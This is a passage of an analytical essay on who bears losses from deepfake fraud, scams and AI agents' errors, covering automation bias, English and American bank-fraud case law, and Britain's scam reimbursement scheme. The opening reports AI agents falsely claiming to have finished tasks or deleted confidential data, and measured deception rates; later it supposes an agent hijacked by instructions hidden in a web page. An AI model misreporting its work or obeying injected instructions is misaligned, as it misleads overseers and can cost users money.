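Agents other than Replit's have also made false reports. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six agents email accounts, chat access and control of their own computers, and invited 20 researchers to try to make them fail over two weeks. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that it had not. Some said they had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. The researchers were looking for failures and did not count successes, so the study shows that recent models do this but not how often.

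When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it estimated that 2.1 per cent of the model's answers in ordinary conversations were deceptive when it reasoned before replying, down from 4.8 per cent for an earlier model, o3. It counted misreporting what a tool had returned as deception. Those models are now old, and an agent on a long task has more opportunities to misreport than a chatbot answering one question, so the figure is only a rough guide. Even at 2 per cent, a manager who read 50 reports a day would receive about one false report daily, with nothing to distinguish it from the other 49.

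### Automation bias

People are bad at catching occasional errors by a machine that is usually right. Psychologists call the tendency to accept its output automation bias, and expertise only partly protects against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced readers classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 to 45 per cent.

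The participants were trained, had the evidence in front of them, and had no task other than checking. The laboratory study was small, and the suggestion was wrong for 12 of the images, which is probably more often than a hospital would tolerate. A more accurate system would make fewer errors, but its users might also trust it more. The paid testers in Anthropic's study, who missed most of the dangerous commands, seem to have had a similar problem.

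Automation bias is also a reason to be cautious about deepfake detectors. In Müller and Choong's game, a detector was right about 94.5 per cent of the voices. But the 95 detectors that Postiglione and colleagues tested on home videos averaged 53.7 per cent, barely better than guessing. An employee with doubts about a call might drop them if the software wrongly marked it as genuine. A firm can reasonably use a detector as an extra warning, but it should not let a clean result replace the call-back.

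### What care can reasonably require

The person deceived can seldom judge whether a voice, face or report is genuine, but they can follow a check that somebody has made practical.

| Deception | What a careful person can do | What the organisation must provide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloned voice or face | Call back before paying, however genuine the caller seems | A compulsory rule, reliable phone numbers and a second approver for large sums |
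| Phishing email | Report doubts, and report a click at once | Logins that a stolen password cannot open, and no penalty for prompt reports |
| An agent's false report | Look at the result itself before an important decision | Logs that the agent cannot edit, and time to read them |
| An agent's unauthorised act | Stay within the permissions given and stop the agent if something looks wrong | Narrow permissions, separate test data and backups the agent cannot reach |

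An employee who knows the call-back rule and skips it to save time has little excuse. Neither does an engineer who tells a client that a backup exists because an agent reported one, when checking would take a minute. If the firm has no rule, or expects one engineer to verify hundreds of agent reports a day, most of the fault lies with whoever designed the work.

Checking every report would remove most of the benefit of using an agent, so someone also has to decide which ones to check. That decision belongs to the deployer, which knows how serious an error would be but may not always know how the agent fails. According to Secure Agentics, Britain's data protection regulator suggested in January 2026 that leaving governance to end users would not always be workable and that suppliers might eventually have to build in the controls.

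The pensioner has no employer to write a call-back rule or require a second approver. A bank is the only organisation that handles her payment before the criminal receives it.

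## How courts divide fraud losses between banks and customers

The rules courts use to divide fraud losses predate voice cloning. The thief usually disappears, leaving the bank and its customer to dispute who bears the loss. Courts generally start by asking who ordered the payment. If someone other than the customer ordered it, for example with a forged signature or a stolen password, the payment is unauthorised and the bank usually bears the loss. If the customer ordered it, the payment is authorised and the customer usually bears the loss, even if a lie prompted the order. The pensioner who sent £5,000 to a criminal using a clone of her daughter's voice therefore made an authorised payment.

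### Forged cheques

In *Price v Neal* (1762) a forger wrote two bills in another man's name, each ordering Price to pay £40. A bill worked much like a cheque. Price paid Neal, who had acquired the bills in good faith, then discovered the forgery and sued unsuccessfully to get his money back. Lord Mansfield held that Price should have satisfied himself that the handwriting was genuine before he paid, and that Neal had no duty to inquire. A bank that pays a forged cheque is in Price's position. It can't charge its customer, who never ordered the payment, and it usually can't recover the money from an innocent person who received it.

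In *London Joint Stock Bank v Macmillan* (1918), the House of Lords let a bank charge a firm the full amount of a cheque that the firm's clerk had altered. The clerk had given his employer a cheque for £2 to sign, with spaces around the figure and the amount in words left blank. After the employer signed, the clerk changed the £2 to £120, filled in the words and cashed the cheque. The Lords held that a customer must take reasonable care to draw a cheque in a way that doesn't make forgery easy.

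An economist would probably approve of both results because each put the loss on a party that could easily have prevented it. Price could compare the signature with others, and the firm could have filled in the blank space in seconds.

The customer's duty is narrow, though. In *Tai Hing Cotton Mill v Liu Chong Hing Bank* (1985), an appeal from Hong Kong, an accounts clerk forged his managing director's signature on about 300 cheques over several years. The company had poor controls and had not checked its bank statements properly. Its banks still bore the loss, because the judges refused to extend the customer's duty from drawing cheques to running its business.

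### *Philipp v Barclays*

The leading English case on authorised payments began in February 2018, when a criminal contacted Robin Philipp, a retired doctor. The criminal claimed that he was from the Financial Conduct Authority and was working with the National Crime Agency to investigate a fraud inside HSBC and the investment firm where Dr Philipp kept much of his savings. He persuaded Dr Philipp and his wife Fiona to move their money into "safe accounts".

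The couple did make some checks. According to the Court of Appeal in *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2022), Dr Philipp rang what he thought was HSBC's fraud department but reached the criminal. He also received a call that showed the National Crime Agency's number, which the criminal had encouraged him to look up online.

According to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), a police officer visited the couple on 5 March and told them she believed somebody was defrauding them. The criminal had persuaded them not to cooperate with the police, and on the same day Dr Philipp moved £950,000 from his investments to his wife's account at Barclays. On 10 and 13 March the couple went to Barclays branches and sent £400,000 and then £300,000 to two companies in the United Arab Emirates. Dr Philipp falsely told the cashier that he had dealt with the first company before.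 Barclays rang Mrs Philipp before each transfer, and she confirmed both.

The police did not contact Barclays until 16 March. The bank froze the account at once. Three days later it refused to send another £250,000, although the couple invented an urgent contract to get the payment through. After a third police visit the couple accepted that they were victims of fraud, and on 27 March Mrs Philipp reported it to the bank.

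She sued Barclays for the £700,000, arguing that a bank must hold back a payment while it has reasonable grounds to believe that the order is an attempt to misappropriate the customer's money. She said the warning signs included the size and destination of the payments, and the fact that she had never paid these companies before. Barclays asked the court to dismiss the claim without a trial, arguing that it owed her no such duty.

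Her argument relied on *Barclays Bank v Quincecare*, a 1988 decision about a company chairman who stole money the bank had lent to his company. The judge thought a bank must make inquiries if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody with authority over an account is stealing from its owner. Customers have occasionally won on this basis. In *Singularis v Daiwa* (2019), an investment bank paid out about $204 million on the orders of a company's sole shareholder, despite obvious signs that he was defrauding the company. The courts held the bank liable but cut the damages by a quarter because the company had been careless too.

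The High Court dismissed Mrs Philipp's claim, but the Court of Appeal reinstated it. Lord Justice Birss reasoned that a bank acts as its customer's agent when it makes a payment, and would be at fault for going ahead if it knew that the payment would put the customer's money in a thief's hands. Earlier judges had already held that a bank that was less than certain should still stop if the circumstances would make an ordinary prudent banker inquire. Birss's reasoning did not depend on whether a dishonest director or a deceived customer had given the order.

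Barclays replied that such a duty would be unworkable, and the High Court had agreed, but the Court of Appeal thought that only a trial could settle the point. A voluntary code from 2017 already covered how bank staff could recognise suspicious transactions. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides complaints by what is fair rather than strictly by law, reported upholding about three quarters of customers' complaints about authorised scams. The code and the uphold rate both suggested that banks could do what Mrs Philipp wanted.

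The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision in July 2023. Lord Leggatt wrote that a bank must carry out its customer's clear instruction promptly and that it is "not for the bank to concern itself with the wisdom or risks". The duty of care governs how a bank carries out an instruction that is unclear or leaves the bank a choice, but it can't give the bank a reason to disobey.

Lord Leggatt kept the result of the *Quincecare* line of cases but replaced the explanation. A director's authority to sign cheques does not extend to stealing from the customer, so the customer has not authorised a dishonest director's order. A bank with reason to suspect such theft must find out whether the customer really wants the payment. Mrs Philipp gave the order herself and wanted the transfer, although she wanted it because a criminal had lied to her. Lord Leggatt added that whether banks should reimburse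 such victims is a question of social policy, which judges should not decide. Parliament had just provided for a reimbursement scheme, though it would not have covered payments abroad.

Critics complained that the law protected companies from theft by their directors better than it protected individuals from fraud by strangers. Lord Leggatt answered that the rule about dishonest agents also protects individuals, such as the holder of a joint account. That is true, but the law still protects a joint account holder better from theft by her husband than from fraud by a stranger on the telephone, even if the payments look equally suspicious to the bank.

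The ruling would also be a serious obstacle if a firm in Arup's position sued its bank in England. The Arup employee was honest, so if the employee had authority to order the payments, the instructions were the firm's own, and 15 large transfers in a week would not have obliged the bank to question them. A Hong Kong judge had already confined the *Quincecare* duty to cases involving dishonest agents in 2021.

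The Supreme Court left open one possible exception. If a bank has reliable information that the customer lacks, for example from the police, it may have to tell the customer and check that they still want to pay. That was not Mrs Philipp's situation, because she already knew everything that she said should have alerted Barclays. The exception could become important as banks get better at detecting fraud. A bank may know, for example, that three other customers have reported the account a customer is about to pay, while that customer has no way to find out.

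Barclays' standard terms gave it a right to refuse suspicious payments, which it used to stop the Philipps' third transfer, of £250,000. Lord Leggatt pointed out that this right did not oblige the bank to refuse payments. Without the clause, the Philipps might have been able to sue the bank for any loss the delay caused, even though stopping the transfer saved their money.

It is also doubtful that a duty to ask questions would have saved the first £700,000. The couple had ignored a police officer who warned them in person, and they had lied to the bank. The High Court judge thought a trial was needed to decide whether they would have ignored the bank as well, but no trial took place.

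### Getting the money back

One part of Mrs Philipp's claim survived. Barclays knew of the fraud on 27 March but did not try to recall the money until 31 May. The Supreme Court thought it arguable that the bank should have acted sooner, though it called the likelihood of recovering anything slim.

Other victims have since taken up this argument. In *Barclay-Ross v Starling* the High Court gave a victim a final opportunity to rewrite her claim this way, and the judge said she could claim only for losing a real and substantial chance of recovery, according to Freshfields, a law firm. If prompt action would have had a 10 per cent chance of recovering £700,000, she could expect about £70,000. Norton Rose Fulbright, another law firm, notes that no trial has yet tested such a claim.

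If banks have a duty to try to retrieve money lost to fraud, it falls on the victim's own bank. In a case described in Mondaq's *No tortious duty of retrieval owed by the receiving bank*, the High Court struck out a retrieval claim against Santander, which held the account that received the money, because the victim was not its customer.

Victims can occasionally get around this. In *Hamblin v Moorwand* (2025), criminals had collected two victims' money through a company's account at a payment firm. The victims sued the firm in the company's place, treating the company as the one that had lost the money, and won under the rule about dishonest agents. This approach will seldom help, because the account's nominal owner must itself be a victim of whoever controlled the account.

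### Stolen passwords and American businesses

In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted, governs most large electronic payments by businesses. A bank that pays on a thief's order must normally refund its customer, unless the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a password and a changing code, and the bank proves that it followed the procedure in good faith. The customer then bears the loss unless the customer can prove that the thief did not get in through its own staff or systems.

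The judge decides whether the bank's security procedure was commercially reasonable, considering facts including the customer's wishes, the size and frequency of its usual payments, the other procedures the bank offered, and the procedures similar banks and customers use. Three cases show how much these details affect the decision.

In January 2009 an employee of Experi-Metal, a Michigan manufacturer, followed a link in a fake email from Comerica, the firm's bank, and typed in his login details. Thieves used them to send 93 payments worth $1.9 million in a few hours, many of them to eastern Europe. Comerica recovered all but about $560,000. In *Experi-Metal v. Comerica* the judge ruled before trial that the bank's security procedure was commercially reasonable, but in 2011 he ordered it to refund the unrecovered money. Good faith under Article 4A requires both honesty and fair dealing by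 the standards of the trade, and Comerica could not prove it had met those standards. It had kept sending wire transfers for a customer that hardly ever made them, and had let one of the firm's accounts, which normally held no money, run up an overdraft of about $5 million.

In *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves took about $589,000 from a construction company in Maine in six payments, and the bank recovered about $243,000. The bank's software had given these payments far higher risk scores than the company's usual ones, but nobody at the bank looked at the scores or told the customer. The bank had also lowered the threshold for asking security questions from $100,000 to $1, which gave any spying software on the customer's computer many more chances to record the answers. The federal appeals court in Boston held that the bank's security procedure as a whole was not commercially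 reasonable, and the bank later settled.

The customer lost in *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014). Thieves used a stolen login to send $440,000 to Cyprus from the account of Choice Escrow, a Missouri firm that handled money for property sales. The bank had offered dual control, which requires one employee to prepare a payment and another to approve it. Choice Escrow declined in writing, after a warning about the risk, because often only one of the two employees was in the office. The appeals court held that dual control would have been reasonable for this customer and that a customer who turns down a reasonable safeguard accepts the consequences.

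Courts reach these questions only if the customer did not authorise the payment. If a criminal uses a cloned voice to persuade an employee to reveal a password, then sends the money himself, the firm can rely on Article 4A, as Experi-Metal did. If he persuades the employee to send the money, the payment is authorised and the quality of the bank's security procedure hardly matters. The employee makes much the same mistake in both cases, but the firm could recover everything in the first and nothing in the second.

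### What the receiving bank knew

*Studco v. 1st Advantage* (2025) made it much harder in several American states to win claims against the bank that receives stolen money. *Fourth Circuit Limits Beneficiary Bank Liability in BEC Schemes, Requires Actual Knowledge* (Hardy, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports that hackers posing as a supplier emailed Studco, a metal fabricator, to say that the supplier had changed banks. Studco did not call to check, although the emails contained bad grammar and inconsistent phone numbers. It sent more than $550,000 to an account at 1st Advantage, a credit union in Virginia. The account belonged to a woman whom the criminals had also deceived into thinking the payments were for property deals.

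Studco's payment orders gave the supplier's name but the woman's account number. The credit union's software flagged the mismatch each time, but it produced hundreds to thousands of such warnings a day, and nobody read them. Article 4A lets a receiving bank rely on the account number alone unless it knows that the name does not match. The trial judge held that the credit union would have known about the mismatch with due diligence, and ordered it to pay.

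The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed this decision in March 2025. It held that an individual employee must actually have known about the mismatch at the time, and that judges may not combine what different employees and computers had noticed. The court thought that automated payments would be much less efficient if banks had to check names against account numbers, and that the loss should fall on whoever dealt with the criminals.

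Judge James Wynn agreed with the result for a different reason. He thought an employee might have learned of the mismatch before the last two payments, but that Studco had to claim from its own bank, which could then pursue the credit union.

Studco Building Systems' *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (2025) asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. It argued that credit union staff had handled at least twelve highly suspicious visits in person and reviewed the account at least 33 times, including in an investigation by the director of compliance. This is one side's account, though it fits Judge Wynn's doubts. The brief also cited two Eleventh Circuit decisions that would treat a bank as knowing what it would have learned if it had used due diligence to pass information to the right people. The banks won both cases, so the looser standard doesn't guarantee that victims win. CU Times (2025) reported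 that the Supreme Court declined on 6 October to hear Studco's case.

Under the Fourth Circuit's rule, a bank is less likely to be held liable if nobody reads its warnings. But the trial judge's rule could have been expensive. A system that requires an exact match will flag every abbreviation and misspelling, and staff who must read thousands of false alarms a day will miss the real ones. Requiring banks to investigate a mismatch only when a large payment is going into a personal account would cost much less. A regulator could write a rule that specific more easily than a court interpreting the word "knowledge".

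### American consumers

Consumers have more protection. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its implementing rules, Regulation E, a consumer who reports a stolen login within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. The bank must investigate by set deadlines and often has to restore the money in the meantime. Mondaq's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies to Consumer Wire Fraud* calls these provisions more demanding than those of Article 4A. The act exempts certain transfers between banks, and courts long assumed that the exemption covered any wire transfer a consumer ordered.

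New York's attorney general, Letitia James, challenged this assumption when she sued Citibank in January 2024 over thieves who had got into customers' accounts online and wired money out. She argued that the bank makes separate transfers when it takes money from the consumer's account on an electronic order and when it sends that money to another bank, and that only the second is exempt. PYMNTS's *Judge Rules New York Lawsuit Against Citibank Can Proceed* reported that the trial judge let the case continue in January 2025.

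If a thief wires $40,000 from a saver's account and James is right, Citibank would usually owe the saver nearly all of it. If she is wrong, the saver bears the whole loss, provided the bank followed a reasonable security procedure in good faith and the thief got in through the saver's own computer.

Banks called the ruling novel and warned that they might have to restrict consumers' access to wires (Bachman 2025, *Banks Say Court's 'Novel' Ruling Upends Wire Transfer Business*). Two other federal appeals courts had ruled that the act does not cover wires, but *Does Regulation E Apply to Consumer Online Wire Transfers* (Adams and Reese) explains that neither had considered the argument for splitting the payment into parts.

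The Second Circuit heard Citibank's appeal on 6 April 2026. Perera (2026) reported in *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* that the judges seemed receptive to the bank. They had not ruled by 4 May, when Cozen O'Connor wrote in *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies* (2026) that it expected a decision later in the year.

Even if James won, the ruling would not help an American pensioner in the same position, because Regulation E limits consumers' losses only from unauthorised transfers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief tricked the consumer into revealing a password and then used it, but not if the consumer sent the money. Law360's *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit* reports that a federal judge dismissed a claim that the bank had ignored red flags while scammers took nearly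 $4 million from a man's family trusts.

James has also sued Early Warning, the company that runs the Zelle payment network. She says the network's design enabled more than $1 billion in scams. A New York judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2026 (Pape, 2026, *Early Warning loses bid to toss NY Zelle fraud suit*), though that ruling does not decide whether the accusations are true. A public official can bring a case like this even if the victims have no contract with the network. The case also concerns how a company built its product, much as a claim against an AI developer would.

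### When an AI agent makes the payment

No reported judgment yet seems to address whether a bank must refund a payment that a deepfake prompted or that an AI agent made by itself. Courts can apply the existing rules to deepfakes, because a cloned voice is just another means of deception. Payments made by agents are harder to resolve. Major banks have started to block agents from customers' accounts, and lawyers expect the dispute to reach the courts, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

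Suppose an American consumer gives an AI agent her bank login to pay the gas bill, and it sends $2,000 to the wrong company. Under Regulation E, if a consumer gives another person her login, a payment by that person does not count as unauthorised until she tells the bank to stop accepting their orders. She therefore bears the loss if a court treats the agent like such a person, and probably also if it treats the agent as a tool, because the payment then looks like her own order. She might have a claim against the agent's developer, but the developer's terms probably cap what it owes.

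The customer's position is better if a criminal has taken over the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that it reads. Nobody she trusted ordered the payment, so it resembles one made with a stolen password. The bank would reply that she gave the password to software that strangers could manipulate. But under Regulation E, a consumer's carelessness does not increase her share of the loss. A business would do worse, because under Article 4A it would have trouble proving that the thief did not get in through its own systems.

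### Applying the bank cases to AI incidents

The outcomes of the cases above mostly depend on who gave the instruction, who chose the safeguard and who knew about the danger. These questions can also help assign blame outside banking, though not equally well for operators, deployers and developers.

Who gave the instruction matters most for the operator, but it settles who bears the loss without showing who deserves blame. As between Arup and its bank, the employee's order counted as Arup's order, but that doesn't mean the employee was careless or owed Arup anything. Mrs Philipp lost her main claim although no court found that she had been careless, and the High Court judge who first dismissed it expressed "acute sympathy" for the couple. This test also can't be applied when nobody gave an instruction, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

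The question of who chose the safeguard applies best to deployers. A company that switches off an agent's approval step after a clear warning resembles Choice Escrow, which declined dual control in writing after BancorpSouth offered it and explained the risk. The comparison is fair only if the company had a real choice. A warning deep in a developer's documentation is much weaker evidence that a deployer accepted a risk. PocketOS's founder says he did not know what his key could do.

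*Patco* applies to both developers and deployers. More security questions made that bank's customers less safe. Similarly, an agent that asks its user to approve every trivial command may train them to approve dangerous ones too. A company should therefore not escape responsibility merely by showing that a person clicked "approve".

The most useful question about a developer is what it knew, but the Fourth Circuit's test for knowledge would be a bad model. If a claimant had to show that one person knew everything, splitting the information between teams would protect the company. OpenAI, for example, might have been able to use that defence for the warnings it missed before the Hugging Face attack. In negligence law, it is usually enough that the defendant should have known. The stricter test comes from the wording of Article 4A, which is meant to keep payments fast and final, and there is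 no similar reason to protect a developer that doesn't read its own logs.

The comparison with banks fails when the parties have no contract. Philipp's claim depended on her agreement with Barclays, and the Article 4A cases depended on a procedure that the bank and its customer had agreed on. The victim of a cloned voice has no contract with the voice-cloning company, whose customer is the criminal. The company's closest equivalent is the bank that holds the criminal's account, and the victims lost against such banks in both *Studco* and the Santander case. Even those banks were legally required to verify their customers' identities, whereas makers of cloning software usually are not.

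AI companies may also lack the account history that made the frauds on Experi-Metal and Patco stand out. A bank can see that a customer who rarely sends wires has sent 93 in one morning. A company using an agent for the first time has no normal pattern to compare with, and a developer whose model anyone can download can't see how it is used. This excuse weakens as agents build up records. A deployer with six months of an agent's logs can tell that the agent has never deleted a database before, and a court could reasonably expect the deployer to set up an alert for deletions.

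Article 4A also puts the whole loss on either the bank or the customer, even in close cases, and *Philipp* did the same for the payments themselves. Lord Leggatt noted that legislators have more freedom than courts and can limit how much a victim recovers, exclude some kinds of payment, and split the loss between the sending and receiving banks.

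## What happened when Britain made banks repay deceived customers

Parliament provided for the reimbursement scheme shortly before the Supreme Court decided *Philipp*, and the scheme took effect on 7 October 2024. Since then, British banks and other payment firms have had to repay most individuals whom criminals trick into sending money, even if the firms did nothing wrong. In June 2026 Britain was still the only country to require this, according to Seers, a Reuters journalist.

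### How the rule works

Many large banks had already promised refunds under a voluntary code from 2019. In 2023, firms that had signed the code repaid 68 per cent of what their customers lost. Other firms repaid 17 per cent, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. These figures come from Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the payments regulator commissioned. Under the code, the bank that held the criminal's account generally paid nothing.

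The compulsory rule protects individuals, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten staff, so Arup would be far too large to qualify. The payment must go through Faster Payments, the network that moves money between British accounts almost instantly, or CHAPS, which handles large same-day transfers. It must also arrive in a British account that the customer does not control. The rule does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, transfers between two accounts at the same bank, or ordinary disputes with traders, such as a builder who does poor work.

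The pensioner who sent £5,000 to a criminal who used a clone of her daughter's voice would qualify, provided that his account was at another British bank. Her own bank could deduct an excess of up to £100, so it would owe her at least £4,900, normally within five business days. It would then collect half of what it paid her from the criminal's bank. Each bank owes its half even if it can prove that it was careful. Banks must repay up to £85,000 per claim, and more than 99 per cent of qualifying claims are below that cap.

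A customer's carelessness matters only if it amounts to gross negligence, a much higher bar than an ordinary lapse, and only if it leads the customer to break one of four duties. Frontier Economics lists them in the evaluation's technical volume:

- to consider clear warnings that a payment is probably a scam;
- to report the scam promptly, and within 13 months of the last payment;
- to answer the bank's reasonable questions about the claim;
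- to report the scam to the police, or let the bank do so, if asked.

The list does not include ringing the daughter back, so the pensioner would keep her refund unless she had recklessly ignored a warning from her bank. If a vulnerability made it materially harder for her to protect herself, the bank could not refuse the refund on grounds of gross negligence or deduct the excess.

In the economists' terms, this is strict liability with a very narrow defence. It also splits the cost equally between two parties whatever each of them did. In the worked example of the deepfake call, an equal split gave the voice-cloning company too little reason to act. But half is far more than criminals' banks had paid before. A British firm in the same position as the credit union in *Studco* would owe half of each qualifying loss whether or not anyone had read its warnings. Firms that had signed the code,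 by contrast, could now pass on half of refunds they had been paying in full. Frontier acknowledged that this might weaken their reasons to prevent fraud.

### Whether fraud fell

Frontier compared the average month from April to December 2023, before the regulator had settled the final rules, with the average month in the year from October 2024. It left out the months in between, when firms were already preparing. The data came from 19 firms that handle 95 per cent of Faster Payments, and Frontier adjusted for the summer peak in losses. It assigned each scam to the month when it happened and counted only those that victims reported within six months, so that recent months would not look better just because some victims had not yet come forward.

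On this basis, losses were about 21 per cent lower, or £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million sent fell from £181 to £116, so the drop was not simply due to people sending less money. Frontier also estimated about 34,800 fewer cases a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, but rose again in spring and summer 2025. Most of that increase came from low-value frauds, such as purchase scams, in which the victim pays for goods that never arrive.

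It is harder to say how much of the fall the rule caused because, as with Denmark's law on reporting aviation incidents, there was no comparison group. The rule applied to every firm at once. Frontier therefore looked at which firms improved most, and found the largest changes where the rule raised a firm's costs most, as expected if the rule was responsible. The five firms that had received the most stolen money relative to their size cut that rate by between 52 and 94 per cent. Among the five that had received the least, the best result was a 23 per cent cut, and some made no progress. One firm outside the old code told Frontier that the rule had prompted a review led by its chief executive and was "the main driver behind the investment" that followed. It bought new detection software and began to hold back risky payments.

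This is fairly good evidence that the rule mattered, but the pattern has other possible causes. Firms that have an unusually bad year tend to improve the next year anyway. The authorities also introduced other safeguards at about the same time. The regulator extended Confirmation of Payee, which checks whether the name a customer types matches the account, to more firms in October 2023 and October 2024. From 30 October 2024, a new law let banks hold suspicious payments for longer. Frontier thinks the name check had most of its effect earlier, since the biggest banks had used it since 2020. That argument is good for the total but weaker for the smaller firms that joined later, which may include some of those that improved most.

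Frontier did not claim to know exactly how much of the fall the rule caused, but the Payment Systems Regulator attributed all of it to its policy when it announced the results. The rule's effect could also be larger than £73 million, because without it criminals with better AI tools might have stolen more each year.

Figures from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, seem to contradict this. UK Finance (2026) reported that APP losses rose by 19 per cent in 2025, to £576.4 million. According to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), losses in the first half of 2026 were £316 million, 22 per cent more than in the same period a year earlier.

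Much of the disagreement between UK Finance's and Frontier's figures for 2025 comes from how they count losses. UK Finance records a loss when the bank closes the claim, and it includes payments abroad and losses by larger companies. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims banks closed in 2025 concerned payments made before the rule. When Frontier sorted its data by claim date and left out investment scams, the two sources broadly agreed.

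That explanation is weaker for 2026, when the rule was more than a year old. Cases rose by 25 per cent in the first half of the year, and about 69 per cent of them were purchase scams, which victims tend to notice soon after paying. Fraud is therefore probably growing again, at least in smaller cases. Frontier's data end in September 2025, so its 21 per cent figure covers only the first year, and the change may not have lasted.

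### Who gained and who paid

Before the rule, firms repaid 54 per cent of the money that customers lost to domestic APP fraud, and afterwards they repaid 65 per cent. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports a higher figure because it counts only qualifying claims. On that measure, firms repaid £316 million, or 88 per cent of the money lost, in the 18 months to 31 March 2026. Customers made about 438,300 claims, of which about 301,500 qualified. Firms closed 82 per cent of claims within five business days. Mrs Philipp had waited more than five years to learn that most of her claim had failed.

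Refunds still depend heavily on where the victim banks. Firms that had signed the old code repaid between 48 and 94 per cent of losses, and the others between 21 and 45 per cent. Some of this gap comes from differences in record-keeping and in the kinds of fraud that customers suffered, but firms also apply the exceptions differently. For example, the share of claimants they classed as vulnerable ranged from 2 to 38 per cent. Under the rule, nobody has to decide whether the bank was careless, but someone still has to assess the customer.

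The total that firms paid in refunds did not change, because they repaid a larger share of a smaller sum. Their other costs rose by an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for detecting and preventing fraud. The remaining £13 million to £14 million went on handling claims, settling disputes and reporting to the regulator, or about 5p for every pound that victims received in the year to March 2026. That is a small fraction of the cost Shavell reports for American accident litigation. The comparison makes the British scheme look cheaper than it is, since the 5p covers only firms' extra costs and leaves out public bodies such as the ombudsman. Still, a large difference is to be expected when nobody has to prove that the bank was at fault.

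Frontier subtracted the extra costs from the £73 million fall in losses and got a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. It did not count higher refunds as a benefit to society, because a refund only moves a loss from the customer to the bank. Customers gained about £39 million a year in extra refunds and avoided another £34 million in losses that nobody would have repaid.

The net benefit depends on which other effects are counted. Losses on payments to foreign accounts, which the rule does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Some criminals probably changed their methods to avoid the stronger checks, though nobody knows how many. If the rule caused the whole increase, it cost victims £39 million a year. Frontier expects that scams that take longer to come to light also fell, which would add £18 million to the benefits. With both adjustments, the result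 lies between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million.

Without those adjustments, the savings cover the extra costs only if the rule caused at least 60 to 77 per cent of the measured fall, so the financial case for it is close. Frontier still judged the overall effect positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule and because being deceived does harm that a refund cannot repair. In a survey for the regulator, 85 per cent of victims described long-term effects.

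The costs also fell unevenly. For most firms, the change in refunds was less than half a per cent of revenue, but for one firm it was 2.6 per cent. Small firms worry more about a run of large claims. The evaluation came too early to show whether the rule will discourage new firms from entering the market.

### Whether customers became careless

The regulator sees no sign in its figures of the moral hazard critics had warned about, in which people take less care over a loss that somebody else will bear. Over the 18 months to March 2026, firms rejected 3 per cent of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. In the last three months, they rejected about 1,700 claims, or 2 per cent, for that reason.

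The low rejection rate is weak evidence about customers' behaviour, because it counts only the cases where a firm was willing and able to use the exception. Firms told Frontier that the exception is difficult to use even when they think a customer was careless. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims on this ground and others rejected none, which probably reflects differences between the firms more than between their customers. It would be more informative to know how often people went ahead with a payment after a warning, before and after the rule.

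False claims, in which a customer invents a fraud to get a refund, made up only 0.5 per cent of claims by value. A few firms suspect there are more that they cannot prove.

A better reason to doubt that the rule made people careless is that few had heard of it. In January 2025 only 24 per cent of consumers knew that it existed, and only half of victims asked for their money back. The rule's effect on behaviour has therefore hardly been tested, and customers may behave differently once most of them expect a refund.

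Carelessness would probably show up early in purchase scams, since the sums are fairly small and buyers choose whom to trust. Purchase scams are among the cases that have risen, but more fake sellers on online marketplaces would produce the same rise, and the published figures cannot separate the two explanations. The figures for the first 18 months therefore rule out a sudden, large increase in carelessness but not a gradual one.

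### Making telephone companies and online platforms pay

Banks object that they pay for frauds that begin elsewhere. In the first half of 2026, 58 per cent of APP cases began on online platforms and 16 per cent over telephone networks, and each route accounted for a third of the losses. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, wants technology and telecoms companies to contribute money. It has an obvious interest, but Which? (2026), a consumer group that often criticises banks, also accused Meta and other technology companies of letting fraudsters run rampant. The argument is sound in principle, because a platform that removes one fraudulent advert may prevent hundreds of payments that banks would otherwise have to catch one at a time. That would make the platform the cheapest cost avoider for that kind of scam.

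Britain has not yet acted on this. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027. The regulator plans to consider giving clearer guidance on customers' duty of care and collecting yearly data on the platforms that fraudsters use. Publishing the data would embarrass some platforms but not make them pay anything.

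Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since 16 December 2024, covers telephone companies as well as banks. Banks' duties include sending customers real-time alerts and letting them freeze their accounts at any hour. Telephone companies must filter out text messages that contain known malicious links. If the bank broke one of its duties, it bears the whole loss. If the bank complied but the telephone company did not, the telephone company bears the loss. If both complied, the customer bears it.

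The order makes claims easier to decide, since a checklist is simpler to apply than a general standard of care. It also gives companies little reason to do more than the list requires, whereas a British bank saves money from any precaution that works. It covers only phishing that lets a criminal take the money himself, so a customer who is persuaded by a cloned voice to make the payment gets nothing from it.

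Australia's parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It requires companies in designated industries to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams, with fines that can exceed A$50 million. The government planned to start with banks, telephone companies and digital platforms such as social media. Victims have no automatic right to a refund. They must complain to the company, and then to an ombudsman, that the company failed in its duties, which can be hard for an outsider to prove. The duties bind an industry only after a minister designates it, and in November 2025 the Treasury was still consulting on the designations and the detailed codes.

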